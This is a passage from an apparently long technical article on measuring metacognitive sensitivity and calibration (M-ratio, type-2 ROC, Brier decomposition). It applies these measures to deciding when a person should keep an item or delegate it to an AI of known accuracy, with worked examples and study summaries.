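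Neither measure has replaced the M-ratio. Rahnev compared 17 measures, found that many depended strongly on task performance, and concluded that none was perfect. *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) calls the M-ratio the "quasi-gold standard" and tests it in simulations built on several models of confidence. Whether the M-ratio is independent of task performance depends on which of these models is right. A process measure has the same weakness, because its noise estimate depends on a correct account of where the noise comes from.

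### Why the M-ratio can exceed 1

If confidence depended only on the evidence used to choose the answer, the true M-ratio could not exceed 1. Estimates above 1 occur, however, and measurement error does not explain all of them.

People often keep thinking after they answer. Fleming lists three sources of extra information: hunches, further processing of what the person saw, and knowledge of other influences on their performance. *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* adds evidence that accumulates in parallel with the evidence for the decision. A radiologist who signs off a scan and then recalls the patient's history may rightly lose confidence in the diagnosis.

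Mamassian and de Gardelle build this into their model as a "confidence boost", which ranges from 0, where all the noise that affected the answer also affects the rating, to 1, where none of it does, as if someone had told the person the truth just before they rated their confidence. Noise in the rating lowers efficiency and boost raises it, so the M-ratio can be 1 even when there is a good deal of both. Estimating the boost separately requires more than two confidence levels or several levels of difficulty. In their simulations, it also took about 2,000 ratings, compared with about 100 for overall efficiency.

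An M-ratio above 1 can also be an artefact of mixed difficulty. In the earlier example, a person sees 50 sharp and 50 blurry photographs, gets 45 and 25 of them right, and says "confident" for exactly the sharp ones. If each photograph has two possible labels and the person favours neither, their overall accuracy of 70% corresponds to a d′ of 1.05. Their H is 0.64 and their F is 0.17, and an ideal self-monitor would need a d′ of about 2.08 to match those rates. The M-ratio is therefore about 2, although within each group of photographs their confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

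Laboratory procedures can produce a milder version of this. In *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, Rahnev and Fleming (2019) found that continually adjusting the difficulty to hold a person's accuracy steady inflates metacognition scores. Unequal widths also inflate them, as in the earlier example of a value of 2.40 against a d′ of 1.7, and so does sampling error when d′ is close to zero.

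### Assumptions and delegation

In the laboratory tasks used to measure meta-d′, people choose between two possible answers and rate their confidence after each choice, and the difficulty stays about the same throughout. Delegation at work often has none of these features.

The requirement that a task have two possible answers is the hardest to work around. Reading a scan as "tumour" or "clear" meets it, and so does approving or refusing a loan. Labelling a photograph with one of ten names doesn't, because d′ is the distance between two distributions and this task would have ten. Writing a paragraph or naming a capital city doesn't meet it either, because neither task has a fixed set of options.

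Cacioli's (2026) *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* tested four language models on trivia questions, with 224,000 answers in all. An earlier version calculated M-ratios by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli. This method derives d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio has to be close to 1 however well the model monitors itself. The remaining differences between models closely followed the relative spread of confidence for right and wrong answers (a rank correlation of 0.95). Cacioli withdrew the M-ratios. The fault lies in the arithmetic, so it would affect people's answers in the same way.

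Open answers are also hard to mark as right or wrong. Cacioli's automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, often because the right name was inside a longer sentence. Correcting the scores moved a model from first to third of four in how informative its confidence was. A firm that tests its staff with open questions could similarly misjudge employees who give long answers.

The assumption that evidence is normally distributed suits faint signals better than factual knowledge, as Ana and Ben show, even if their questions have only two options. Neither was ever sure of a wrong answer, but under this assumption an ideal self-monitor always makes a few confident mistakes, however high their d′. No finite meta-d′ therefore fits their data, and both M-ratios are infinite. Padding the empty cells would produce ordinary-looking values, but their size would depend mostly on the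 padding. The M-ratio was meant to allow a fair comparison between people, but it can't compare these two.

Mamassian and de Gardelle stress that estimating meta-d′ precisely requires a single level of difficulty. This is a drawback for studying delegation, where much of a person's skill may lie in recognizing that an item is hard.

The remaining assumptions are that confidence uses the same evidence as the answer and that the person rates it after answering. Delegators, however, decide before attempting the task, when there is no "tumour" or "clear" answer to show which side the confidence criteria belong on. The calculation is still possible if the person later answers, because each earlier rating can go into the table beside the eventual answer. Nagamura and Onishi estimated M-ratios this way, from bets and ratings that people gave before the memory test.

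Those figures should be interpreted differently, however. A radiologist who predicts from the patient's notes alone whether they will read the scan correctly hasn't yet seen most of the evidence, so an M-ratio of 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean they lost 60% of it. A low value could come from poor self-monitoring or from an uninformative preview, and a delegator who studied each item for longer would raise it without becoming more self-aware.

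### What to use instead

It is sometimes easier to change the test than the measure. Instead of asking for the capital of Australia, a researcher can show a candidate answer and ask whether it is right, as Siedlecka and colleagues did with anagrams. There are then two possible responses, so d′ can be calculated. But this tests how well people check answers, and delegators who have to produce answers may know their limits better or worse than the test suggests.

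When difficulty varies within a two-option task, Mamassian and de Gardelle's model fits all the difficulty levels together. It also handles continuous ratings without binning them, and allows for people who overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. For free recall, where people answer from memory, Fleming and Lau point to the Stochastic Detection and Retrieval Model. In this model, a person draws two related samples of evidence about each item, one that leads to the answer and one that leads to the rating. Fitting the model estimates how strongly the two samples are correlated. It was designed for recalling one class of items, such as a studied list, and its results are harder to interpret than a single ratio.

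Some studies of open answers have returned to type-2 d′, which applies the ordinary d′ formula to H and F. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it because meta-d′ requires two alternatives. Type-2 d′ doesn't have that restriction, but it does have the fault that Galvin and colleagues identified. *How to measure metacognition* reports that changes in a person's willingness to say "confident" distort type-2 d′.

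*The future of metacognition research* notes that the simple correlations work for any task. The area under the type-2 curve does too. Since these measures vary with task performance, they are safest for comparing people with similar accuracy, or one person under two equally hard conditions.

Another option borrows from information theory. *Metacognitive Information Theory* proposes measuring how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* tests the approach on people matching faces. Cacioli uses this version:

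efficiency = information that confidence gives about correctness / total uncertainty about correctness

Both quantities are in bits. An efficiency of 0 means the ratings carry no information about which answers are right, and 1 means they show exactly which ones are. For the person with four certainty levels and 70 right answers, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.88 bits. Knowing the rating reduces this to 0.77 bits on average, so the ratings supply 0.11 bits, and the efficiency is 0.13. Small samples make this figure too high because chance patterns look like information. Cacioli corrected for this by randomly shuffling the ratings many times and subtracting the average result.

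The formula doesn't assume normal distributions or a fixed number of answers. Cacioli also tested it on a task close to delegation, letting models decline the questions on which they were least confident. Ranking the models by their gain in accuracy gave the same order as ranking them on this measure. However, the test covered only four models, and the area under the type-2 curve gave the same ranking.

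Dividing by total uncertainty only partly adjusts for how often a person is right. Ana's ratings remove 57% of the uncertainty about her answers and Ben's remove 18%, because Ben guesses four times as often.

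## How calibration differs from telling right answers from wrong ones

If the person with four certainty levels had answered "95%", "80%", "65%" and "50%" instead of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the area under their type-2 curve would still be 0.73, because the area depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. As Fleming and Lau point out, a rating of 4 means little outside the experiment, whereas anyone can check the calibration of a percentage by counting how many of the answers given that percentage were right. A person can be perfectly calibrated even if their confidence doesn't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

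### Calibration curves

With those four percentages attached, the person's 100 answers look like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46 | 40 | 87% | 8 points |
| 80% | 27 | 18 | 67% | 13 points |
| 65% | 16 | 8 | 50% | 15 points |
| 50% | 11 | 4 | 36% | 14 points |

A calibration curve plots the percentage of answers a person gets right against their stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. All four of this person's points lie below. Their stated confidence averages 81% and they get 70% right, so they are overconfident by 11 percentage points overall.

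The overall figure can hide errors that cancel out. Someone who says "90%" and "50%" equally often, and is right 70% of the time in both cases, has an average confidence of 70%. Researchers therefore often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the size of the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The ECE is 0.20 for the person whose errors cancel out and 0.11 for the person in the table. With few answers per bin, even a perfectly calibrated person will usually have an ECE above zero, because the proportion of right answers in each bin varies by chance.

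### Murphy's split of the Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, depends on both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. At 95% confidence, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one. People get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe.

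The person in the table scores 0.191. Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = average of (stated confidence − actual rate at that confidence)²

resolution = average of (actual rate at that confidence − overall rate)²

uncertainty = overall rate × (1 − overall rate)

The averages run over all the answers. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. Fleming and Lau call this term "calibration". Uncertainty depends only on how often the person is right, and at 70% it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Resolution measures how far the actual rates at different confidence levels spread out around the overall rate. For this person it is

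0.46 × (0.870 − 0.7)² + 0.27 × (0.667 − 0.7)² + 0.16 × (0.500 − 0.7)² + 0.11 × (0.364 − 0.7)² ≈ 0.032

The reliability term is 0.013, and 0.013 − 0.032 + 0.210 equals the score of 0.191. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, and equals it only if the answers at each confidence level are either all right or all wrong. This person's resolution is about 15% of that maximum, close to the 13% from the information-based measure.

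The stated percentages appear in the reliability term but not in the resolution term. If the person replaced their four labels with the actual rates of 87%, 67%, 50% and 36%, reliability would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.178, but resolution would stay at 0.032. The split is exact only when all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence, so it is approximate for slider ratings that are later sorted into bins. Like the area, resolution depends on accuracy. Someone who is right 95% of the time can't have a resolution above 0.0475, however well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

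### Two people with 70% accuracy

Two people each get 70 of 100 items right. Person C reports 70% confidence on every item. Person D reports 90% confidence on every item they got right and 80% on every item they got wrong.

| | Person C | Person D |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 17 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.31 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.199 |
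| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.210 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| AUROC2 | 0.5 | 1 |

C is perfectly calibrated and D is badly calibrated, but only D's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, so anyone who looked only at those scores would think C and D judge their own answers about equally well.

D is adapted from an example in Fleming and Lau in which the person gets 60% right. They suggest that her resolution could be higher if she used more varied ratings. By their own formula it is already at its maximum, because she gives one rating to all her right answers and the other to all her wrong ones. Moving the ratings closer to 100% and 0% would improve her calibration.

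Suppose C and D can each hand items to an AI that has a 77% chance of being right on any item. Both use the seemingly sensible rule of keeping an item only if their confidence exceeds the AI's accuracy. C's confidence is always 70%, so C hands over everything and scores 77%. D's confidence is always at least 80%, so D keeps everything and scores 70%. C scores higher, even though D can tell perfectly which of their own answers are right and C can't tell at all, because the rule doesn't correct for D's overconfidence.

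Moving D's cut-off to 85% reverses the result. D keeps the 70 items they can do and hands over the other 30, of which the AI gets about 23 right, for a team score of about 93%. The earlier score of 90 was lower because it was based on the AI doing worse than usual on those 30 items. Keeping the 77% cut-off and relabelling "90%" as "100%" and "80%" as "0%" would have the same effect.

No such change would help C. With a cut-off below 70%, C keeps every item and scores 70%, and with a higher one, C hands over every item and scores 77%. Relabelling C's "70%" as some other number leads to one of the same two results. To beat the AI, C would have to notice differences between items that their confidence doesn't yet reflect.

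### Correcting a known bias

To find D's cut-off, someone has to mark a sample of D's answers and compare the results with D's stated confidence. A few dozen answers would be enough for D. D has to answer every item in the sample without delegating any.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, make the same distinction. They note that researchers can often correct calibration afterwards but can't easily improve an agent's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They used existing data in which 145 people had labelled distorted photographs and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. To remove overconfidence and underconfidence, they replaced each person's three ratings with that person's actual accuracy at each level, and did something similar for the AI's confidence. They then took whichever answer had the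 higher expected accuracy. People whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones still contributed to more accurate teams, after allowing for their own accuracy and the AI's. The results look somewhat better than they should because the corrections came from the same photographs used to score the teams, and a computer made every choice between the two answers.

Relabelling people's confidence ratings helps only if their confidence bias stays the same. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* reviews many experimental changes that raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. If a hospital corrected its radiologists' confidence using scans from an old machine, the correction might therefore no longer fit when a new machine produces crisper images. The same problem could arise when a worker moves to a different kind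 of case.

Feedback can also correct bias, because people can use it to adjust their own confidence ratings. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom learned after every trial of a visual task whether they had been right. Feedback improved their calibration, but even after seven days of training it had no effect on how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that calibration is the easier of the two to change, though only for simple visual judgements, where people may have little left to learn about their own errors. Feedback might help more in a task like identifying dog breeds, where a worker who finds out that they always confuse two breeds could lower their confidence on those items in particular.

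There is also evidence that training can improve more than calibration. Carpenter and colleagues found that feedback on people's confidence judgements, rather than on their answers, made those judgements more accurate, even on a memory task they hadn't trained on (as reported by Ngai and Gilbert, 2026, in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*). Rouy and colleagues have since criticised those findings.

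### What bias costs people who choose for themselves

Outside the laboratory, usually nobody marks a person's answers and adjusts their cut-off. People decide by how confident they feel, so bias does lower the team's accuracy. With their original labels, the person with four certainty levels would keep all 73 items labelled 95% or 80%, because both figures are above the AI's 77%, and the team would score about 79%. With corrected labels, they would keep only the 46 items in the top group, where they are right 87% of the time, and the team would score about 82%.

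All of that loss comes from the second group, where they say "80%" but are right only 67% of the time. Their overconfidence in the other three groups causes no loss, because the corrected figures lie on the same side of 77% as the stated ones. Bias affects delegation only when it moves an item across the cut-off, but the ECE includes every gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed how strongly people act on their confidence. They asked 121 people to predict from short company reports whether share prices would rise or fall. Each person made 20 predictions and could revise each one after seeing an AI's prediction and its stated accuracy, which the researchers randomly set at 51% or 80%. When the two predictions differed, people switched to the AI's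 42% of the time if their confidence was low and 23% of the time if it was high. Confident people switched 30% of the time when the AI's stated accuracy was 80%, while unconfident people switched 40% of the time when it was only 51%.

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that controlling people's confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%. That figure is the relative increase in how often people accepted correct advice, from 28% at high confidence to 41% at low confidence, not a gain in accuracy. The experiment did not change anyone's confidence. At low confidence, people also accepted wrong advice more often, 43% of the time compared with 21% at high confidence, so making everyone less confident might do more harm than good. Getting the benefit without the harm would require lowering people's confidence when the AI is right and raising it when the AI is wrong, but someone who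 knew which cases were which wouldn't need the person's judgement.

### Calibrating people's self-confidence

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether better calibration helps people work with an AI. In its three studies, people saw eight facts about someone, such as age, occupation and education, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

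In the first study, 94 people judged 20 cases. For each case they gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%, saw an AI's answer, and made a final decision. People with a larger ECE more often ended up wrong both when the AI was right (a rank correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). These correlations don't show that poor calibration led people to misuse the advice, because someone who knows little about incomes will tend to have a large ECE and to make more wrong final decisions, whatever the AI's answer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a person's own accuracy affects these two measures.

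The second study compared three ways of improving calibration, with 241 people and no AI. One group had to consider why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third first worked through 20 extra cases, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and then saw a summary with their calibration curve. Considering why an answer might be wrong and practicing with feedback both lowered the ECE compared with a control group, but betting didn't. Betting may still be a good way to find out what people know, as Nagamura and Onishi's memory experiment suggests, even if it doesn't correct the percentages they state. All three methods made people more accurate at the task. The control group was the worst calibrated, but its members rated their own confidence as more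 appropriate than people in the first and third groups did.

Ma and colleagues used the feedback method in the third study, partly because people had found it less demanding than arguing against their own answers. Of the 117 participants, 57 had the feedback session and 60 did not. All then judged 20 cases with an AI that displayed its confidence and was right on 15. The feedback group had a lower expected calibration error and was less likely to end up wrong when the AI was right, but no less likely to when the AI was wrong. Its final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%, while the other group's was not.

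Better calibration probably did not cause this. The feedback group was already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's answers, and its final accuracy wasn't significantly higher. The group had practised on 20 extra cases with the right answers supplied, and practice can also lower the ECE of overconfident people, because their accuracy rises towards the confidence they already stated.

The most informative result for delegation is how people did when they disagreed with the AI. With only two possible answers, every disagreement is a discordant item, and Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on these. Each person saw only 20 cases and disagreed with the AI on some of them, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also didn't separately measure how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so it can't show whether feedback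 changed that too.

Feedback made people more likely to choose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AI's calibration before trying to improve people's.

Later work suggests that calibration may not last once people start working with an AI. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make the same kind of income judgements, each making 40 alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence also averaged 80%. People's average confidence moved towards the AI's while their accuracy stayed at about 64%, and some of the shift remained after the AI was gone. Most people were overconfident to begin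 with, but less than they would have been at the AI's confidence level, so the shift made their calibration worse. The shift was smaller among people who learned after each case whether they had been right.

In the same experiment, people with a larger ECE tended to belong to less accurate teams. The correlation was −0.22 when people made the final decision and −0.43 when a computer took the more confident of the two answers. The second correlation may be stronger because an overconfident person's wrong answers then automatically override the AI's right ones. These correlations have the same weakness as those in the first study by Ma and colleagues, because people who are worse at the task tend to have both a larger ECE and a less accurate team.

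Calibration can be enough when the decision is about a whole batch of items instead of single ones. Ngai and Gilbert studied such decisions by letting people delegate to reminders instead of an AI. People had to remember instructions about numbered circles, and could either rely on memory for ten points per success or set reminders for fewer points. Someone who remembers 60% of the instructions unaided and all of them with reminders should switch to reminders once each reminded success is worth more than six points. To choose well, people need to know their average success rate but not which instructions they will forget.

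In the first experiment, half of the 164 participants predicted their own score five times during practice and saw the true score after each prediction. People with this training switched to reminders at 0.8 points below the best switching point, compared with 1.6 points below for people without it. A second experiment, with 416 people, didn't reproduce the average shift towards less use of reminders. People who had the training were somewhat closer to their own best switching point, whether they had been using reminders too much or too little, but Ngai and Gilbert hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Predicting scores without seeing the true score didn't clearly help.

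## From type-2 sensitivity to the accuracy of the human-AI team

Someone who delegates item by item can calculate the team's expected score from their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and the type-2 rates H and F. The area under the type-2 curve affects this score only through the values of H and F it makes possible, so the same area can add several points to one team's score and none to another's.

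### The team-accuracy formula

Let p be the share of all the items that the person would get right, and a the AI's accuracy. Assume for now that the AI has the same chance of being right on every item, however hard the person finds it. The person keeps a share H of the items they would get right and a share F of the items they would get wrong. Kept right answers then make up pH of all the items and kept wrong answers (1−p)F. The AI gets everything else and answers a share a of it correctly, so team accuracy T is

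T = pH + a[1 − pH − (1−p)F]

Rearranging gives a more useful version:

T = a + (1−a)pH − a(1−p)F

If the person hands over everything, the team's score is a, the AI's accuracy. Relative to that baseline, each right answer the person keeps adds only 1−a, because the AI would probably have got that item right too, and each wrong answer they keep subtracts a.

The person with four certainty levels gets 70 of 100 items right. If they keep only the answers they rated 4, H is 0.57 and F is 0.20. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, the formula gives 0.77 + 0.092 − 0.046, or 81.6%. Counting items gives the same result. The person gets 40 of the 46 items they keep right, and the AI gets 77% of the other 54 right, or about 41.6, for a total of 81.6 out of 100.

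With perfect metaknowledge, the formula would simplify to a + (1−a)p, or 93.1%, which is 16.1 points above the AI's accuracy alone. With this person's actual metaknowledge, the team gains 4.6 of those points.

### When the team beats its members

The team does better than the AI alone when the points from right answers kept outweigh the losses from wrong ones:

H/F > a(1−p) / [(1−a)p]

It does better than the person alone when

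(1−F)/(1−H) > (1−a)p / [a(1−p)]

Only the comparison with the stronger member is demanding. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the right-hand side of the condition for beating the person is below 1, and even someone who hands over items at random meets it. Beating the AI is harder. For a person who is right 70% of the time, the requirements are:

| AI's accuracy | H/F needed to beat the AI | Right answers needed per wrong answer kept | Most that metaknowledge could add |
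|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 1.4 | 3.3 | 16.1 points |
| 95% | 8.1 | 19 | 3.5 points |
| 99% | 42 | 99 | 0.7 points |

The person who keeps only the answers they rated 4 has an H/F of 2.9 and keeps 6.7 right answers for every wrong one. That is enough for the team to beat the 77% AI alone, but not the 95% AI. With the 99% AI, keeping one wrong answer out of 100 items puts the team below the AI alone. Even if the person also kept all 70 of their right answers, the team's expected score would be 98.7%.

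### Where to set the cut-off

Lowering the cut-off by one rating level moves the person along their type-2 curve, raising both H and F. This improves the team's accuracy if (1−a)p times the rise in H is greater than a(1−p) times the rise in F. The slope of that stretch of the curve must therefore be greater than a(1−p) / [(1−a)p], the same quantity as in the condition for beating the AI.

The slope multiplied by p/(1−p) gives the odds of being right at that rating. These odds must exceed a/(1−a), the AI's odds of being right. So the best rule is to keep an item when the person's chance of getting it right is greater than a. The person's overall accuracy doesn't appear in this rule because it matters only through their chances on particular items.

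For the person with four certainty levels, who is right on 87%, 67%, 50% and 36% of items from the top rating down, the team scores are:

| AI's accuracy | Keep nothing | Keep the 4s | Keep 3 and above | Keep 2 and above | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.0 | 61.6 | 68.8 | **70.4** | 70.0 |
| 60% | 60.0 | 72.4 | **74.2** | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| 70% | 70.0 | **77.8** | 76.9 | 73.7 | 70.0 |
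| 77% | 77.0 | **81.6** | 78.8 | 74.5 | 70.0 |
| 95% | **95.0** | 91.3 | 83.7 | 76.5 | 70.0 |

With the AI that is 95% accurate, the best plan is to delegate every question, because even answers with a confidence rating of 4 are right only 87% of the time. Keeping those questions would lower the team's accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

The team's lead over its better member is largest, at 7.8 points, when the person and the AI are equally accurate. The formula then reduces to T = p + p(1−p)(H − F), so any increase in H − F increases the lead. The same self-knowledge adds less as the gap between the person's accuracy and the AI's grows, whichever of them is more accurate.

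The slope rule goes back at least to *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* (Metz, 1978), which used the average net benefit of a diagnostic test to find the best compromise among its errors. An appendix from the National Academies explains that the slope of an ROC curve at any point is the ratio of the heights of the two distributions at the corresponding criterion. This is why the slope converts directly into odds.

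Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, carried the idea over to confidence. They asked how much evidence an observer should require before reporting high confidence, and found that the answer depends on the observer's goal. If the goal is to earn a reward that depends on both confidence and correctness, everything turns on one quotient:

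Q₂ = (reward for low confidence when wrong − reward for high confidence when wrong) / (reward for high confidence when right − reward for low confidence when right)

Delegation fits this scheme if "high confidence" means keeping the item. Keeping it scores 1 if the person is right and 0 if they are wrong. Handing it over scores a on average either way. Q₂ is then (a − 0)/(1 − a), or a/(1 − a). Maniscalco and colleagues also show that maximising reward is equivalent to reporting high confidence only when the chance of being right exceeds some threshold, with Q₂ equal to the odds at that threshold. Here the threshold is a, the same rule as the one derived from the slope.

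The quotient also accounts for factors that the accuracy formula ignores, such as the effort of answering. If answering an item takes effort worth 0.05 of a right answer, the rewards for keeping it become 0.95 and −0.05, and the threshold rises from a to a + 0.05. Someone working with the AI that is 77% accurate should then keep an item only if they are more than 82% likely to get it right.

For an ideal self-monitor in a two-option task, Maniscalco and colleagues give the cut-off in units of evidence. If a radiologist favours neither diagnosis and half the scans show tumours, the cut-off lies at this distance from the midpoint between the two bell curves:

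distance = ln[a/(1−a)] / d′

If the AI is right 77% of the time, a radiologist with a d′ of 2 should keep the 71% of scans whose impressions are more than 0.60 from the midpoint. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the cutoff rises to 1.47 and the radiologist should keep about a third of scans. A colleague with a d′ of 1 should keep 28% of scans with the 77% AI and fewer than 1% with the 95% AI. The stronger radiologist and the 95% AI would together score 96.0%, one percentage point more than the AI alone.

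Other natural goals lead to the wrong cut-off for delegation. Someone might want to be confident when right and unsure when wrong as often as possible. Maniscalco and colleagues show that this requires reporting high confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, but a delegator should use that rule only if the AI is right half the time. Another goal is to maximise H − F. For an unbiased observer who sees both kinds of stimulus equally often, that means being confident whenever the chance of being right is above their own average, which suits delegation only if the AI is exactly as accurate as they are.

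These results assume that confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer. When it doesn't, no simple formula gives the best cut-off, so Maniscalco and colleagues simulated an observer with a d′ of 2, who is right 84% of the time. The rewards they chose correspond to an AI that is right 75% of the time. In one version, they added random noise to the evidence before the observer rated their confidence. In another, the evidence mainly shrank. The best cut-off moved closer to the midpoint in both. When the evidence shrinks, the cut-off has to shrink with it. When the evidence is noisy, the observer learns less from each impression and so should probably rely more on their average accuracy, which favours keeping items because 84% is higher than the AI's 75%. Against an AI better than 84%, enough noise would favour handing over everything.

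The simulated observer lost little by ignoring the noise and slightly more by ignoring the shrinkage. Observers with the same M-ratio needed different cut-offs depending on what had degraded their confidence, so a firm could not calculate from its staff's M-ratios when each person should delegate. Counting how often each person is right at each confidence rating, and comparing that with *a*, would be easier and would work.

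People may not find the best cut-off on their own. Maniscalco and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people could earn more by adjusting their confidence reports but did not adjust them fully. The explanations included loss aversion and difficulty combining rewards with how common each stimulus was.

### What an area is worth

Calculating team accuracy from the area under the type-2 curve requires assuming a shape for the curve. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this for the reverse of delegation, where the AI's confidence varies from item to item and the person is equally confident about every item. The person should follow the AI when its confidence is above a switch-point, the level at which the AI and the person are equally likely to be right. Their formula for the combined accuracy is the team-accuracy formula with the person and the AI swapped.

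Exchanging them back gives H and F for a delegator who uses the best cut-off:

H = 1 − Φ(r), F = 1 − Φ(r + d), where r = [logit(a) − logit(p)]/d − d/2

Here Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x, and logit(x) is ln[x/(1−x)]. The formula assumes that confidence, on the logit scale, follows one bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong ones. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d, and the area under the type-2 curve is Φ(d/√2). For a person who is right 70% of the time, the best possible team scores are:

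| Area under the type-2 curve | AI right 70% | AI right 77% | AI right 95% | AI right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 73.0 | 77.6 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.7 | 76.1 | 79.8 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.8 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 95.2 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 83.3 | 86.1 | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| 1.0 | 91.0 | 93.1 | 98.5 | 99.7 |

Raising the area from 0.7 to 0.8 increases team accuracy by about three percentage points with the 77% AI and a fifth of a point with the 95% AI. It makes no visible difference with the 99% AI.

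Li and Steyvers tested the mirror case on 110 people. In each of 100 rounds, people watched coloured dots fall for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and learned which colour was right. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In the table, the prediction comes from putting each group's accuracy before advice into the formula:

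| AI's accuracy | AI's area | People before advice | Predicted after advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The predictions are close, given that they ignore how people's own confidence varies from round to round. The 55% accurate AI helped people significantly more than the three 66% accurate AIs with areas of 0.89 or less. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion, in which a less accurate partner helps more than a more accurate one because its confidence better separates its correct answers from its errors. By the same calculation, a less accurate worker can be the better choice to share items with an AI.

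The experiment had only 21 to 23 people per AI, and it gave them more help than they would have when delegating. They saw the AI's answer before deciding, and the feedback let them learn how far to trust its confidence. Some evidence also supports the formula when the person's confidence varies. In the image-labelling data described earlier, Li and Steyvers compared predicted with actual combined accuracy for 4,000 pairings of a person and a classifier, and the two correlated at 0.92. The correlation would be just as high if every prediction were too optimistic by the same amount.

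### Equal areas, unequal value

Two people with the same area under the curve can add different amounts to the team's accuracy, because the area doesn't fix the shape of the curve. Suppose Carla and Dev each get 70 of 100 items right. Carla recognises 15 of her 30 wrong answers as wrong and can't tell which of her other 85 answers are right. Her curve runs through the point where F = 0.5 and H = 1. Dev recognises 35 of his 70 right answers as right and can't tell which of his other 65 are right. His curve runs through the point where F = 0 and H = 0.5. Both curves have an area of 0.75.

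Carla can keep her 85 possible answers and hand over the 15 hopeless ones, for a team score of 70 + 15a. Dev can keep his 35 certain answers and hand over the other 65, for a score of 35 + 65a. Either can instead keep everything or hand over everything if that scores higher.

| AI's accuracy | Carla's best team score | Dev's best team score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74.5% | 70% (keeps everything) |
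| 70% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 77% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| 95% | 95% (hands over everything) | 96.75% |

Carla is the better partner for an AI weaker than herself, and Dev for a stronger one. A person working with a strong AI should keep only the items they are almost certain of, which lie at the far left of the type-2 curve. Carla has no such items, so she should delegate everything once the AI is right more than 82% of the time.

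Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, made the general case against comparing ROC areas in this way. When two curves cross, the one with the smaller area can be better at nearly all the cut-offs that anyone will use. Crossing is common because people usually compare classifiers that perform similarly. Hand cites a study of ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was better at every cut-off.

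The objection also applies when the curves don't cross. Hand shows that the area is equivalent to an average loss over many possible values of how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and that the weight on each value depends on the classifier's own scores. Comparing two people by their areas therefore amounts to judging each against a different mix of AIs.

In most of the problems Hand had in mind, nobody knows the cost ratio, but in delegation the AI's accuracy, a, determines it. Keeping a wrong answer lowers the team's expected score by a, and handing over a right answer lowers it by 1−a. A firm that knows a doesn't need the area under the curve, because it can use the best team score on the curve. If the AI is likely to change, Hand's remedy is to use one distribution of cost ratios for everybody. For delegation, that would mean averaging each person's best team score over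 the same plausible range of AI accuracies.

### Why teams need the difficulty left in

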